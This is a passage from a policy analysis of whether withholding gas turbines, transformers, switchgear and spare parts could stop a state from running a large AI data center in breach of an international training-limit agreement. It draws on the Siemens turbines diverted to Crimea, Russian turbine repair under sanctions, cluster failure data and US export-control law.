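**Existing power plants.** A data center could draw its power from a plant that already exists. In 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with a deal for up to 960 MW of the plant's output. If a haven had no spare power, a determined government could order another large user to close. An aluminum smelter that makes 600,000 tonnes a year, for example, uses about 1 GW. The table is based on a price of $60 per megawatt-hour, but a state that owned its power plants could charge the data center whatever it liked.

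Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive generators. They are smaller and less efficient than the best heavy-duty plants, but they arrive nearly complete and can start running soon after delivery. Crusoe ordered 29 of them for Abilene. xAI powered its first Memphis data center partly with gas turbines on trailers, and in 2025 an environmental group counted 35 of them, totaling about 420 MW. The turbines led to lawsuits over air pollution, but a haven's government could waive its own pollution rules.

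The big three also sell many of the aeroderivatives (GE Vernova took orders for 61 in the spring quarter), so a coalition could withhold new ones fairly easily. It would have more trouble withholding used engines. The US company ProEnergy rebuilds the cores of retired airliner engines into 48 MW turbines, and by late 2025 it had sold 21 of them to two data center projects. Airlines around the world own engines of the same family, although a haven would need specialists to convert them.

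The $1 billion estimate comes from an order for a newer design. Boom Supersonic, a US company developing an airliner, announced in 2025 that Crusoe would buy 29 turbines with a total capacity of 1.21 GW, in a deal worth $1.25 billion. Boom had not yet delivered any, so the final price could be higher.

**Piston engines** burn gas in cylinders, like those in a truck engine, and a site can add them a few at a time. VoltaGrid, a US power company, agreed in 2025 to supply Oracle's data centers with 2.3 GW from gas engines. Wärtsilä of Finland sold 15 larger engines, totaling 282 MW, to another US data center for delivery in 2027. Wärtsilä competes with makers in the United States, Austria, Germany and South Korea, and with Chinese companies such as Weichai. The market is much less concentrated than the one for heavy-duty turbines, and ships, factories and hospitals use similar engines.

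A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. The main supplier to data centers is Bloom Energy, a US company, which powers some of Oracle's sites and has promised delivery within 90 days for some projects. In January 2026 the utility American Electric Power agreed to spend $2.65 billion on up to 900 MW of Bloom's fuel cells, or about $3,000 per kilowatt. Fuel cells are quick to install, but a coalition that included the United States could withhold Bloom's.

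Solar panels with batteries could power a data center without gas turbines. Abu Dhabi is building a plant to supply 1 GW around the clock from 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries. The developer expects it to cost about $6 billion and start in 2027. No data center of this size runs on solar and batteries alone, although Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small one in Nevada with 12 MW of panels. China makes most of the world's panels and batteries, so a coalition without China could do little to keep the haven from buying them. The haven would need a sunny climate and tens of square kilometers of land, and satellites would easily spot the panels.

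**Chinese and Russian turbines.** China would be a more useful supplier than Russia to a haven under embargo. Dongfang Electric's 50 MW turbine entered commercial service in China in 2023, and another Chinese group first fired a 300 MW model in 2024. These machines have short operating records, but a haven under embargo would have to be less selective than a bank. Russia's Power Machines makes a turbine of about 170 MW based on an older Siemens design, but Russian makers have struggled to meet demand at home, and a 110 MW Russian turbine broke apart during tests in 2017.

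Higher power costs would probably not discourage a haven that could afford the accelerators. Solar with batteries costs about $3.6 billion more than a gas plant at $2,400 per kilowatt, the price the head of the US power company NextEra quoted in 2025. The difference is about a quarter of the cost of the accelerators, and the haven would recover some of it through fuel savings.

Time matters more. If a site had to wait two years for power, its accelerators would sit idle or arrive later. But a 1 GW site normally takes a year or more to build anyway, and a haven could install engines or fuel cells while it built the rest.

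### The Siemens turbines in Crimea

Russia's use of Siemens turbines in Crimea shows how hard it is to control a turbine after selling it. When Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, the peninsula depended on electricity from the Ukrainian mainland. Russia planned to replace that supply with two new gas plants in Crimea. The European Union banned exports of energy equipment to Crimea, but companies could still sell gas turbines for use in Russia.

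In 2015 Technopromexport, a Russian state-controlled engineering company, bought four turbines from a joint venture in St. Petersburg. Siemens owned 65% of the venture and Power Machines owned the rest. Under the contract, the turbines were for a plant at Taman, in southern Russia just across the water from Crimea, and could not be used in Crimea. Technopromexport then resold them to another company with almost the same name, which was building the Crimean plants.

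In July 2017 a Reuters reporter saw large objects under tarpaulins at a Crimean port. Siemens soon confirmed that all four turbines had reached the peninsula, against its wishes and in breach of the contract. Russia already had the turbines by the time anyone outside the country could prove where they were, even though machines this big were hard to hide.

Siemens sued in Moscow to cancel the sale and recover the turbines. The court refused to seize them during the case, then rejected the claim in December 2017, and Siemens lost on appeal. Russian companies installed the turbines without Siemens's help. The plants started operating in October 2018 and reached their full capacity of about 940 MW in March 2019, roughly a year behind schedule.

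Governments responded mostly by punishing those involved, which did not bring the turbines back. In August 2017 the EU sanctioned three Russian officials and executives and three companies, including Technopromexport. The United States added Power Machines to its sanctions list in January 2018. Years later, prosecutors in Hamburg charged five people over the deliveries.

Siemens's response would be more useful to a coalition. The company temporarily stopped supplying power equipment to Russian state-controlled customers and said its own staff would deliver future turbines in Russia directly to the power plant and install them. A coalition could require makers to deliver and install their turbines themselves everywhere, and to monitor them remotely. These checks might have stopped the Crimean diversion, because Siemens wouldn't have handed over the turbines without a plant at Taman to put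 them in. But they wouldn't stop a haven from using a turbine installed at its declared site to power a data center through the grid.

The case is only partly relevant to an AI agreement. Russia needed electricity for a whole region and wanted turbines of a particular size. A data center can use many small generators, so a haven would have less reason to risk buying large turbines by deception.

### Which havens would a refusal hurt?

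A refusal to sell turbines would barely affect a gas-rich state with idle power plants, which could connect the data center to its grid and burn more of its own gas. Some states already have spare generating capacity. Pakistan, which isn't rich in gas, set aside 2,000 MW of surplus electricity for bitcoin mining and AI data centers in 2025. Several gas-rich states are also buying more turbines. Turbomachinery Magazine lists Qatar and Saudi Arabia among the countries discussing orders with GE Vernova. They would already have any turbines delivered before the coalition acts, although those turbines would eventually need parts and service.

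A gas-rich state without idle power plants would need new generators. If it couldn't get heavy-duty turbines, it could burn the gas in piston engines or small turbines instead, which might delay a 1 GW site by one to three years. If the heavy-duty turbines weren't due until 2031, it might even finish the site sooner with engines.

Withholding gas turbines would most hurt a state short of both gas and electricity. It would have to import fuel, build solar plants or take power from other users. A coalition that included China could make all three much harder by also withholding engines, panels and batteries. The state might still be able to power a smaller site, which would be enough to break a strict agreement.

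For example, a 10 MW site would hold about 3,700 accelerators. If they were only as fast as H100s, they would reach the training limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in about 76 hours, using 760 megawatt-hours of electricity. Ordinary diesel generators could supply that by burning roughly 205,000 liters of fuel, which would fill about seven tanker trucks. At a dollar a liter, the fuel would cost about $200,000.

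## Could withholding transformers keep a data center off the grid?

Withholding large power transformers could delay a data center that needs a new connection to the high-voltage grid, but probably wouldn't leave it without power. A coalition without China couldn't enforce the refusal. Even if China joined, the host country could reuse transformers it already owns or generate electricity on site. Refusing transformers to the whole country would hurt its hospitals and homes more than its data center.

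### Why a large transformer takes so long to make

A transformer has two coils of wire, usually copper, around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil magnetizes the core in one direction and then the other, and the changing magnetism creates a voltage in the second coil. If the first coil has 17 times as many turns as the second, the voltage falls by a factor of 17, roughly the step from a 230 kV line to the 13.8 kV that a data center might use. The current rises by the same factor. In a 110 MVA unit like those at the example 100 MW site, about 280 amperes enter on each of the grid's three wires and 4,600 leave.

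Makers design each transformer around the buyer's grid, load and available space, according to the International Energy Agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025). A transformer built for one pair of voltages may be useless where the voltages differ. The factory needs large ovens to dry the insulation and a high-power laboratory to test the finished unit.

A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that it magnetizes easily in one direction and wastes little energy as heat. This steel makes up more than 20% of a large transformer's cost. Its price doubled between 2021 and mid-2023, partly because some steelmakers switched to making a different grade for electric car motors. Only one mill in the United States makes it (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*).

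Winding the coils is slow, skilled work, much of it done by hand, because a small flaw in the paper insulation can destroy the transformer years later. A new factory therefore has to train people as well as buy machines, and the IEA lists the shortage of specialized workers among the obstacles to expansion.

Copper may become the material in shortest supply. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, modeled the US supply of transformers and related equipment, and copper ran short first, in 2027. But a haven that could build its own transformers would have little trouble finding enough metal for one data center. By Yao and Dvorkin's figures, the example site's two main transformers would contain about 227 tons of steel and 15 tons of copper, and the smaller transformers inside the site would add 49 tons of steel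 and 31 tons of copper.

### Step-up units, small transformers and switchgear

Like large power transformers, generator step-up units are scarce. They raise a power plant's voltage so that the electricity can travel long distances, and a haven needs one if it builds a new plant far from the data center. US demand for these units grew by 274% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 116% for substation transformers, according to POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, which uses figures from the research firm Wood Mackenzie.

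Distribution transformers are much smaller. Utilities mount them on poles or concrete pads, and data centers use similar pad-mounted units to power their computer halls. Schwartz writes in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* that waits for pole-top units had begun to ease by about 2024 because utilities had built up stocks. The wait for pad-mounted units was then about 75 weeks, and Wood Mackenzie expected that shortage to get worse, partly because of data centers.

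The average wait for switchgear was 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. High-voltage circuit breakers can take about 151 weeks, according to Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*. A haven that has a transformer might therefore still have to wait for breakers.

Even a data center that generates its own electricity needs switchgear, so switchgear is harder to avoid than a large transformer. But a coalition would find it difficult to withhold switchgear from one buyer, because companies across Europe, Asia and North America make it, and every factory and hospital uses some.

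### Is the shortage easing?

Published waits for large transformers range from about one year to four. The IEA's 2024 industry survey found the longest, up to four years. Wood Mackenzie's shorter figures are US averages. In January 2026 the head of Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, said in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026) that waits were still as long as 40 months. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) gives only minimum waits. The table shows all the figures in months.

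| Source | Date | What it measures | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | About 2024 | US average, power and step-up units together | 35 |
| IEA | 2024 | Longest waits for large units | Up to 48 |
| POWER Magazine | Spring 2025 | US average, power transformers (128 weeks) | 29 |
| POWER Magazine | Spring 2025 | US average, step-up units (144 weeks) | 33 |
| S&P Global | January 2026 | Longest waits at Hitachi Energy | Up to 40 |
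| Rystad Energy | May 2026 | Most power transformers | More than 12 |
| Rystad Energy | May 2026 | The largest power transformers | More than 24 |

These figures are mostly compatible, since an average of 29 months can include some buyers who wait four years and others who wait just over one. The wait also depends on the transformer's size. The US Department of Energy usually counts a transformer as large from 100 MVA upward, so a 110 MVA unit is at the small end of the class and may arrive sooner than the much larger units that connect whole regions.

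The choice of supplier also affects the wait. Patrick Tarver, a broker, told POWER Magazine that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He blames utilities for buying only from familiar makers on their approved lists. Tarver sells transformers, and he probably starts counting later than Wood Mackenzie does. But he may be right that less selective buyers wait less, and a haven under embargo would be less selective.

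The shortage has probably stopped getting worse for most units. The US averages for 2025 are below Schwartz's earlier figure, and Rystad Energy expected factories with a capacity of nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) to open in 2026. If that is annual output, they could make about 1,800 110 MVA transformers a year. But Rystad doesn't report that waits have fallen, and some big US plants won't open until 2027 or 2028.

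Demand could also grow faster than the new factories can supply. Yao and Dvorkin found that US transformer supply would fall 14.5% short in 2030 if electricity use grew quickly, while slower growth would leave almost no gap. Their model includes limits on materials but not on factories or workers, and it allocates scarce metal to grid transformers first. It may therefore underestimate the transformer shortage.

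None of this would do much to stop a haven that could pay. Some developers already buy places on production lines before they have chosen a site, according to pv magazine, and a haven could do the same. The example site's accelerators would cost about $1.5 billion, and its two main transformers would add less than 2% to that, even at a hypothetical $10 million each.

### Who could refuse the sale?

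China has about 60% of the world's capacity to make transformers, according to *Role as transformer producer enhanced* (Zheng, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The article credits the figure to the IEA. REN21, a renewable energy network, gives the same share. The figure seems to cover transformers of all sizes, so China's share of large ones could be quite different.

China's share of exports is much smaller, because its factories also supply the world's largest grid at home. The IEA found that in 2023 China accounted for a quarter of world trade in transformers above 10 MVA, and that China, South Korea, Turkey and Italy together accounted for half. India, Mexico and Croatia also export large units. Japanese-owned Hitachi Energy and Germany's Siemens Energy have factories in several countries.

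A coalition without China couldn't stop a haven from getting two transformers. Latin America already buys nearly two thirds of its imported transformers from China, and China is one of Africa's main suppliers. Chinese companies also sell complete substations. Chu (2026) reports in *China-made prefabricated substations win favor with global clients* that Qingdao TGOOD built a substation for a 400 kV connection in the Middle East from 24 standard modules, doing all the testing in China and assembling the modules at the site.

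Even if China joined, the coalition would still need South Korea, Turkey, India and several European countries. Large transformers are hard to make, but many more companies can make them than can make heavy-duty gas turbines. Power Peak Digest names India among the countries adding the most capacity. For transformers, the United States also has no obvious equivalent of the chipmaking tools that gave it control over South Korean memory.

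The United States isn't in a strong position to lead a refusal to supply transformers. Its factories met only 20% of its demand for large power transformers in 2025, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*. Even so, the government wants fewer Chinese units on its grid. Under Executive Order 14420, which President Trump signed in August 2026, the Department of Energy must block or impose conditions on purchases of grid equipment linked to certain foreign entities if it finds a security risk, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment*. Implementing rules are due by late December.

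A month after the order, China's Sanxing announced a $132 million contract to supply transformer equipment for a US data center's batteries (Yicai Global, *China's Sanxing Hits Limit-Up on Bagging USD132 Million Equipment Deal*). As with optical transceivers, shutting Chinese makers out of the US market would leave them with less to lose by supplying a haven.

### Managing without a new large transformer

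The easiest substitute is a transformer that the haven already has. Its grid operator could build the data center beside a substation with spare capacity, or take a transformer from a less important substation. If the government closed an aluminum smelter to free up electricity, the smelter's substation could supply the data center too. The voltages would have to match, but the haven could choose the site to suit the transformer.

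A haven could also buy used transformers abroad. In 2023 Lithuania's grid operator sent a large used transformer to Ukraine, where Russian attacks had destroyed many. pv magazine reports that some US companies refurbish old transformers while they wait for new ones. An old transformer is more likely to fail, but a haven might accept that risk if it planned to finish a training run within months.

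A builder could also replace one large transformer with several smaller ones. Five 25 MVA units can together carry more than one 110 MVA unit, as long as their voltages and internal impedance (opposition to alternating current) are similar enough for them to share the load evenly. The site would need more land, breakers and wiring. But more factories can make the smaller units, and a rule that restricted only transformers above 100 MVA wouldn't cover them.

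Generating electricity on site can remove the need for a large transformer. Piston engines and small gas turbines commonly produce power at 11 to 15 kV, the same voltage that leaves the main transformer. A coalition would therefore have to withhold generators as well, which would also be difficult.

### What a national refusal would do to civilians

Almost every home, hospital and waterworks gets its electricity through several transformers. Utilities often put two large ones in a substation so that either can carry the load if the other fails. If a failed unit can't be replaced, the remaining one still supplies power, but one more fault can black out a city district. Hospitals have backup generators, which eventually need more fuel, but many water pumps and sewage plants have no generators.

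Suppose a country has 400 large transformers that last 40 years on average, so it needs about ten replacements a year. A three-year embargo would deny it 30 transformers, each big enough to supply roughly 100,000 homes using an average of one kilowatt. The example data center needs only two. Many old transformers would keep working past their expected lives, but the embargo would still put the power supply of many homes at risk to keep two transformers from the data center.

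Withholding transformers might not deny the data center any, because a government determined to finish the site would give it the first two available and let the rest of the country wait. Something similar can happen without an embargo. Yury Dvorkin told Tuddenham that transformers would go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium", and that small utilities would have to compete with data center companies. He told Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, that he expects ordinary Americans to pay more for less reliable power. In a haven, the government could order the utility to give up its place in line.

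The same objection applies to withholding turbines from a whole country. People who had no say in the data center would lose power before the officials who approved it. Even a coalition that feared human extinction would find this harm hard to justify if the haven could protect the site by shifting the shortage onto everyone else.

### Refusing one site instead of a country

Under a narrower policy, a government would block equipment for the data center but still allow supplies to the rest of the grid. Large transformers suit this policy better than most goods because the maker has to know the voltages, load and location before it can design the unit. The government could therefore require an export license that names the substation. As with turbines, the maker's own staff could then deliver and install the transformer.

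The coalition could also approve replacements one for one. A utility with a failed 110 MVA transformer would get a new one of the same size after inspectors confirmed the old one was beyond repair. This would keep existing customers supplied without adding capacity that the haven could give to a data center. A growing city would need extra capacity, and those orders would require closer checks.

Slow checks can hurt civilians. When the United Nations let Iraq import civilian goods under sanctions in the 1990s, members of the sanctions committee, mainly the United States, held up many contracts for electrical equipment that might have had military uses. UN officials warned that the delays were prolonging power cuts. Bombing in 1991 had already wrecked much of Iraq's grid, so the sanctions weren't the only cause. Still, a coalition would need to approve hospital and water projects quickly.

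The main objection to refusing only one site is that the haven could order a transformer for a city, wait for the installers to leave and move it to the data center. But these units are very hard to move unnoticed. They typically weigh 100 to 400 tons, and some need one of only about ten suitable railcars in the United States, according to the Cobb County Courier. Transport can add months to a project. The transformer would then stand outdoors at the end of a high-voltage line, where satellites could see it.

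Each large transformer also carries a plate with its serial number and ratings. The haven could remove the plate, but the factory keeps the results of its tests on that particular transformer. An inspector who could repeat the tests would have a good chance of identifying it.

As with turbines, the haven could move the electricity more easily than the equipment. It could build the data center next to the city substation and connect the two with cables, so inspectors would have to check the transformer's load as well as its serial number. Sensors in the transformer might reveal the data center, because a large training run can draw nearly the same power day and night, while homes use more at some hours than at others. The haven could mix the data center's load with that of a whole city. It could also disconnect the sensors, but a sudden loss of readings would be suspicious.

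Proving that a transformer had been diverted to a data center wouldn't bring it back. Siemens couldn't recover its turbines after they were diverted to Crimea. The coalition could threaten to refuse the haven's next transformer orders, but this might deprive hospitals of transformers they need.

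## How long can a running data center last without new parts and service?

A haven that finished building before the coalition cut it off could probably keep most of its accelerators running for at least four years. It would need technicians who can take parts from broken servers and a modest stock of spares. Gas turbines would eventually need new blades, but Russia has kept Western turbines running without their makers' help since 2023.

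### How often large clusters break down

The best-known failure data come from Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. Faulty accelerators caused 148, faults in the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory (HBM) 72, software bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35. One broken accelerator could stop the whole run, but software handled nearly all the restarts, and Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

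Meta's newer clusters break down less often for their size. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 accelerators. The Llama 3 rate was 3.8, assuming eight accelerators per server. At the newer rate, a cluster of 50,000 accelerators would still have about 14 interruptions a day. HBM is now the leading cause, at 23% of interruptions, while faulty processors account for 7%.

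Estimates for network links vary much more. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of links and 0.051% of the switches at the top of each rack failed each month, or less than 1% a year for both. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate based on an assumed average of one failure per link every five years, or 20% a year. At that rate, a cluster with 100,000 accelerators would have its first link failure within half an hour.

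The example 100 MW site has about 121,000 optical links. If every failure destroyed one transceiver, the site would lose about 830 a year at Alibaba's rate and 24,200 at the higher rate. The true loss is probably much closer to the lower number, because many link faults are temporary.

### Restarts, resets and replacements

Most interruptions don't use up a spare part. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 accelerators, where restarting the software could resolve 73%.

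Many of the remaining faults need only a reset. For example, when a row of an H100's memory goes bad, the accelerator can replace it with one of 512 spare rows the next time it resets. Operators also take out of use servers that are slow or look likely to fail, as *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes for a cluster of 504 B200s. The number of servers taken out of use would therefore overstate how many have broken.

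The most useful evidence for a haven is the number of accelerators that operators replaced. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta's 448 A100s had 14,821 serious errors in 895 days, but the operators replaced only four of these GPUs, or about 0.4% a year. They replaced two of Delta's 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.8% a year.

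Two replacements are too few for a precise estimate, and the true H100 rate could be as high as 3%. Delta's accelerators were also busy at most about half the time, and liquid cooling kept them at around 40°C. A cluster that trained models day and night would probably wear out faster.

Shilov, a writer for Tom's Hardware, estimates from Meta's Llama 3 data that about 9% of accelerators fail each year. This is probably too high because it counts every interruption caused by a faulty accelerator or its memory as a dead accelerator.

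The Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, gives a longer record. It had 18,688 accelerators at a time. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 30,000, which implies over 11,000 replacements, or roughly 9% of the installed accelerators a year. Some of these replacements may have been preventive.

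*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a far higher failure rate of 30% a year, because Titan's accelerators lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. At that rate, only about 40% would survive for three years. But more than 95% survived that long in the best-cooled part of Titan's cabinets, as Goedecke points out in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, so 30% looks much too high for a well-cooled cluster.

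The most worrying figure for a haven is the broader hardware failure rate in IBM's AI clusters, which *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports was 2–5% a month. The paper also reports that many of these failures required repair by the vendor. A haven would have to do those repairs itself.

### Fifty thousand accelerators with no resupply

Suppose a haven has 50,000 accelerators in 6,250 servers and another 2,500 in storage. That 5% stock of spares would be an ordinary precaution. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that four spare servers were kept for the 60 in use, or nearly 7%, and that hardware problems occurred almost every week.

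If a fraction r of the running accelerators fails each year, the spares last 0.05 ÷ r years. After that, the number still running at time t, in years since the cut-off, is:

accelerators running = 50,000 × e^(0.05 − r × t)

This formula assumes that when an accelerator fails, technicians move the seven working ones from its server into other servers that need them, so the cluster loses only the failed one. If the owner instead switched off the whole server after one failure, the cluster would lose accelerators about eight times as fast once the spares ran out.

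| Failures per year | Strips broken servers | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes or no | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 3% | Yes | 50,000 | 49,500 | 46,600 |
| 3% | No | 50,000 | 46,200 | 28,600 |
| 9% | Yes | 48,000 | 43,900 | 36,700 |
| 9% | No | 36,300 | 17,700 | 4,200 |
| 30% | Yes | 38,900 | 28,800 | 15,800 |
| 30% | No | 6,800 | 600 | Almost none |

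Delta's replacement counts support a rate between 1% and 3%, so a competent owner would probably still have more than 46,000 accelerators after four years. The rows without stripping are too pessimistic for most havens, because software can often keep using a server's other seven accelerators after one fails.

Servers also need other parts. In the Llama 3 run, faults in network cards, power supplies, storage drives, processors, ordinary memory, circuit boards and chassis caused 21 interruptions. At the same rate, the haven's cluster would have about 430 such faults a year. The hardest parts to replace would be those with only one per server, such as the chassis. The haven would need about 41 of these a year. Stripping that many servers, less than 1% of the cluster, could supply them and most of the other parts. The accelerators from those servers would join the stock of spares.

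Some problems can't be fixed without the manufacturer's help. Salpekar and colleagues describe a bug in built-in software that left some storage drives unable to save new data. A haven would need the manufacturer's update to fix this, because swapping in another drive of the same model wouldn't help. Software is much easier to smuggle than hardware, though.

The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Shilov expects accelerators to fail more often after their first year, but Cui and colleagues found no clear trend over two and a half years. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server. NVIDIA started making A100s in 2020. A haven could also make its chips last longer by running them more slowly and keeping them cooler.

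Even if the 15,800 accelerators left after four years at a 30% failure rate were only as fast as H100s, they would reach the draft treaty's limit on a training run in about 18 hours.

### What a gas turbine needs

A data center that generates its own electricity also has to maintain its generators. Heat wears away the coatings on a gas turbine's blades, and every start and stop strains the metal, so operators schedule maintenance by running hours and starts. GE's *Helping maintain high-quality service* advertised maintenance intervals of up to 40,000 hours or 900 starts for the SGT-800, a mid-sized Siemens turbine. A turbine running nonstop would reach 40,000 hours in about four and a half years.

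In a minor inspection, technicians look inside the turbine with a borescope, a small camera on a flexible tube. In a major one, they open the casing and replace or restore the hottest parts. www1.ru (2026), a Russian technology site, describes a six-year service contract for three large Siemens turbines at the Nyagan power plant in Siberia. The contract covers 14 minor inspections, three major ones and three new sets of blades. Each turbine therefore needs about one set of blades in six years.

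Many owners buy this work in advance through long-term service contracts. GE signed a 12-year contract for the Shatura plant near Moscow, covering parts, repairs and staff for maintenance shutdowns. Makers also monitor turbines remotely, using sensor data to spot faults early. A coalition could order its companies to end both services immediately, but the turbines would keep running until they broke down or wore out.

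### Western turbines in Russia

In June 2023, new US sanctions barred American companies from providing engineering services in Russia. GE stopped servicing gas turbines there, which affected power stations with a combined capacity of 5 GW, according to Flin (2023). The sanctions also restricted access to original spare parts and technical drawings. Interfax's *Unipro sees General Electric refuse to service CCGT power units in 2023* reports that GE blocked access from Russia to its monitoring system.

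Shatura was one of the plants that lost GE's support. Its owner, Unipro, set up its own repair center and had Russian factories copy parts it used to import. At another plant, Surgut, Unipro's own specialists assessed the turbines and extended their operation until the next full inspection.

Other Russian companies now sell similar services, including STGT, which holds the Nyagan contract. STGT restored about 4,500 turbine parts in 2025 and installed its first Russian-made blades for large modern turbines at two power plants, according to www1.ru's *Russia has mastered its F-class turbine blades* (2026). www1.ru's *General Electric and Siemens gas turbine repair mastered at Rosatom* (2026) reports that a unit of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, did almost 100 maintenance jobs on GE and Siemens turbines in 2025. These accounts come from the companies doing the repairs, which have little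 reason to publicize breakdowns.

Replacing the turbines has been harder than repairing them. A Russian engine maker said in Interfax's *Russian oil cos interested in replacing imported turbines at fields* (2022) that swapping an imported turbine for another model means replacing almost the whole power system around it. Russia's largest turbine maker, Power Machines, has delivered 30 of 36 turbines late, according to Коммерсантъ's *Минэнерго сообщило о задержке поставок 30 турбин «Силовыми машинами»* (2026). Some steam turbines were two years late, and power companies abandoned 2 GW of modernization projects as a result.

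Ведомости's *Минэнерго не будет создавать программу замены иностранных газовых турбин* (2026) reported in December that Russia's energy ministry had decided against a program to replace foreign gas turbines and wanted owners to repair and modernize them instead.

The loss of Western suppliers has still hurt Russia. IntelliNews links the risk of power shortages partly to a lack of parts and new turbines, and cites a forecast shortfall of up to 1.6 GW by 2030. But foreign turbines make up only about 9% of Russia's generating capacity, so the country can cope with losing some of them. A data center that relied on four turbines would be much more vulnerable.

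Russia also started with advantages that a small haven might lack. GE had repaired turbine parts at a center in Kaluga, south of Moscow, and kept a warehouse there that could supply SGT-800 parts within 24 hours, according to Power Magazine. So Russia had workers who knew the machines. But a small haven could order spare blades before the cut-off and hire Russian repair companies if Russia stayed outside the coalition.

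### Which cut-offs would act first?

A cut-off could cause serious trouble within months for a haven that depended on outside technicians or had few spares. At a 9% annual failure rate, spare accelerators equal to 5% of those installed would last less than seven months. IBM's experience suggests that servers awaiting repair could pile up even sooner if nobody in the haven could fix them. A haven that generated power from imported fuel could run out of fuel within weeks, depending on how much it had stored.

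Denying replacement accelerators and turbine blades would usually take years to have much effect. The timing for turbines depends on when they last had a major inspection. A haven with new turbines might have more than four years before it needed parts, while one with turbines already due for inspection would need them soon. If the data center used the national grid, the government could keep it running by cutting power to other customers.

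Denying the haven new switches, transceivers, transformers or complete turbines would mainly stop it from expanding. As accelerators died, the haven could reuse the switches and transceivers that had connected them. Transformers normally last for decades, and the example 100 MW site has two, either of which can carry the full load. If each had a 1-in-40 chance of failing in any year, the chance of losing both within four years would be about 1%, not counting a fire or attack that destroyed them together. Losing both could shut the site down until the haven found another transformer or generated its own power.

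The hardware would also lose value compared with newer systems elsewhere. Goedecke cites an estimate that NVIDIA's B100 draws twice as much power as the A100 and does five times as much work. A competitor using B100s would therefore get 2.5 times as much computing as a haven using A100s from the same amount of electricity.

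## What law lets governments restrict ordinary networking and power equipment?

Governments can restrict exports of almost anything, including transformers and network switches, if they declare an emergency or impose something close to an embargo. They have much less power to block a single order of ordinary equipment for a country that isn't under sanctions. Most export control law is about weapons, and it contains no general rule against supplying a data center.

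### Why most of this equipment is on no control list

US law puts ordinary goods in a class called EAR99. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to these goods, but they are not on any control list. Large power transformers and most gas turbines for power plants belong to this class. Optical transceivers and most switches are either EAR99 or covered by telecommunications entries with light controls, so sellers can ship them to most countries without a license.

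US rules strictly control the technology for casting single-crystal turbine blades because fighter jets need the same kind of blade. A company can therefore need a license to explain how to make the blades, even if it can export a turbine that contains them without one.

Governments could add more equipment to their export control lists, but the usual process is slow. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, maintains the main international list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members change the list only by consensus, normally at a meeting each December, and then have to update their own regulations. Russia is a member, so it can block any addition. Since 2022, the United States and its partners have adopted some controls outside the group, including ones on quantum computers and chipmaking tools in 2024.

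Transformers would also fit badly with Wassenaar's criteria for choosing which dual-use goods to control. Members have to consider whether buyers can get the product outside the group, and whether governments can describe it precisely and control its export effectively. China, which isn't a member, has most of the world's capacity to make transformers.

### What the United States can restrict

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the act lets the bureau regulate exports of anything under US jurisdiction and keep a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy. The bureau can do both without prior notice or public comment.

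The act's statement of policy also permits export restrictions that fulfill the United States' "declared international obligations". If the country joined an AI agreement, the agreement itself would give the bureau a reason to restrict exports. But the same statement says that one country's controls are less effective when buyers can easily get the goods elsewhere.

**Control lists** describe products, usually by technical thresholds like the one for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They suit goods that differ from civilian ones. A threshold for transformers, such as 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), would cover those used by cities and aluminum smelters as well as data centers, and the bureau would have to distinguish between these uses through licenses.

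**End-use controls**, in part 744 of the EAR, depend on what the buyer will do with the product. A seller generally needs a license for any item, even an EAR99 one, if it knows the item is for nuclear weapons, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. "Knowledge" includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. The existing rules don't cover transformers for data centers, but the bureau could write a rule that did.

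**The Entity List** names particular foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024) sets out the test for adding a buyer. The government needs "specific and articulable facts" that give it reasonable cause to believe the buyer has acted, or might act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one.

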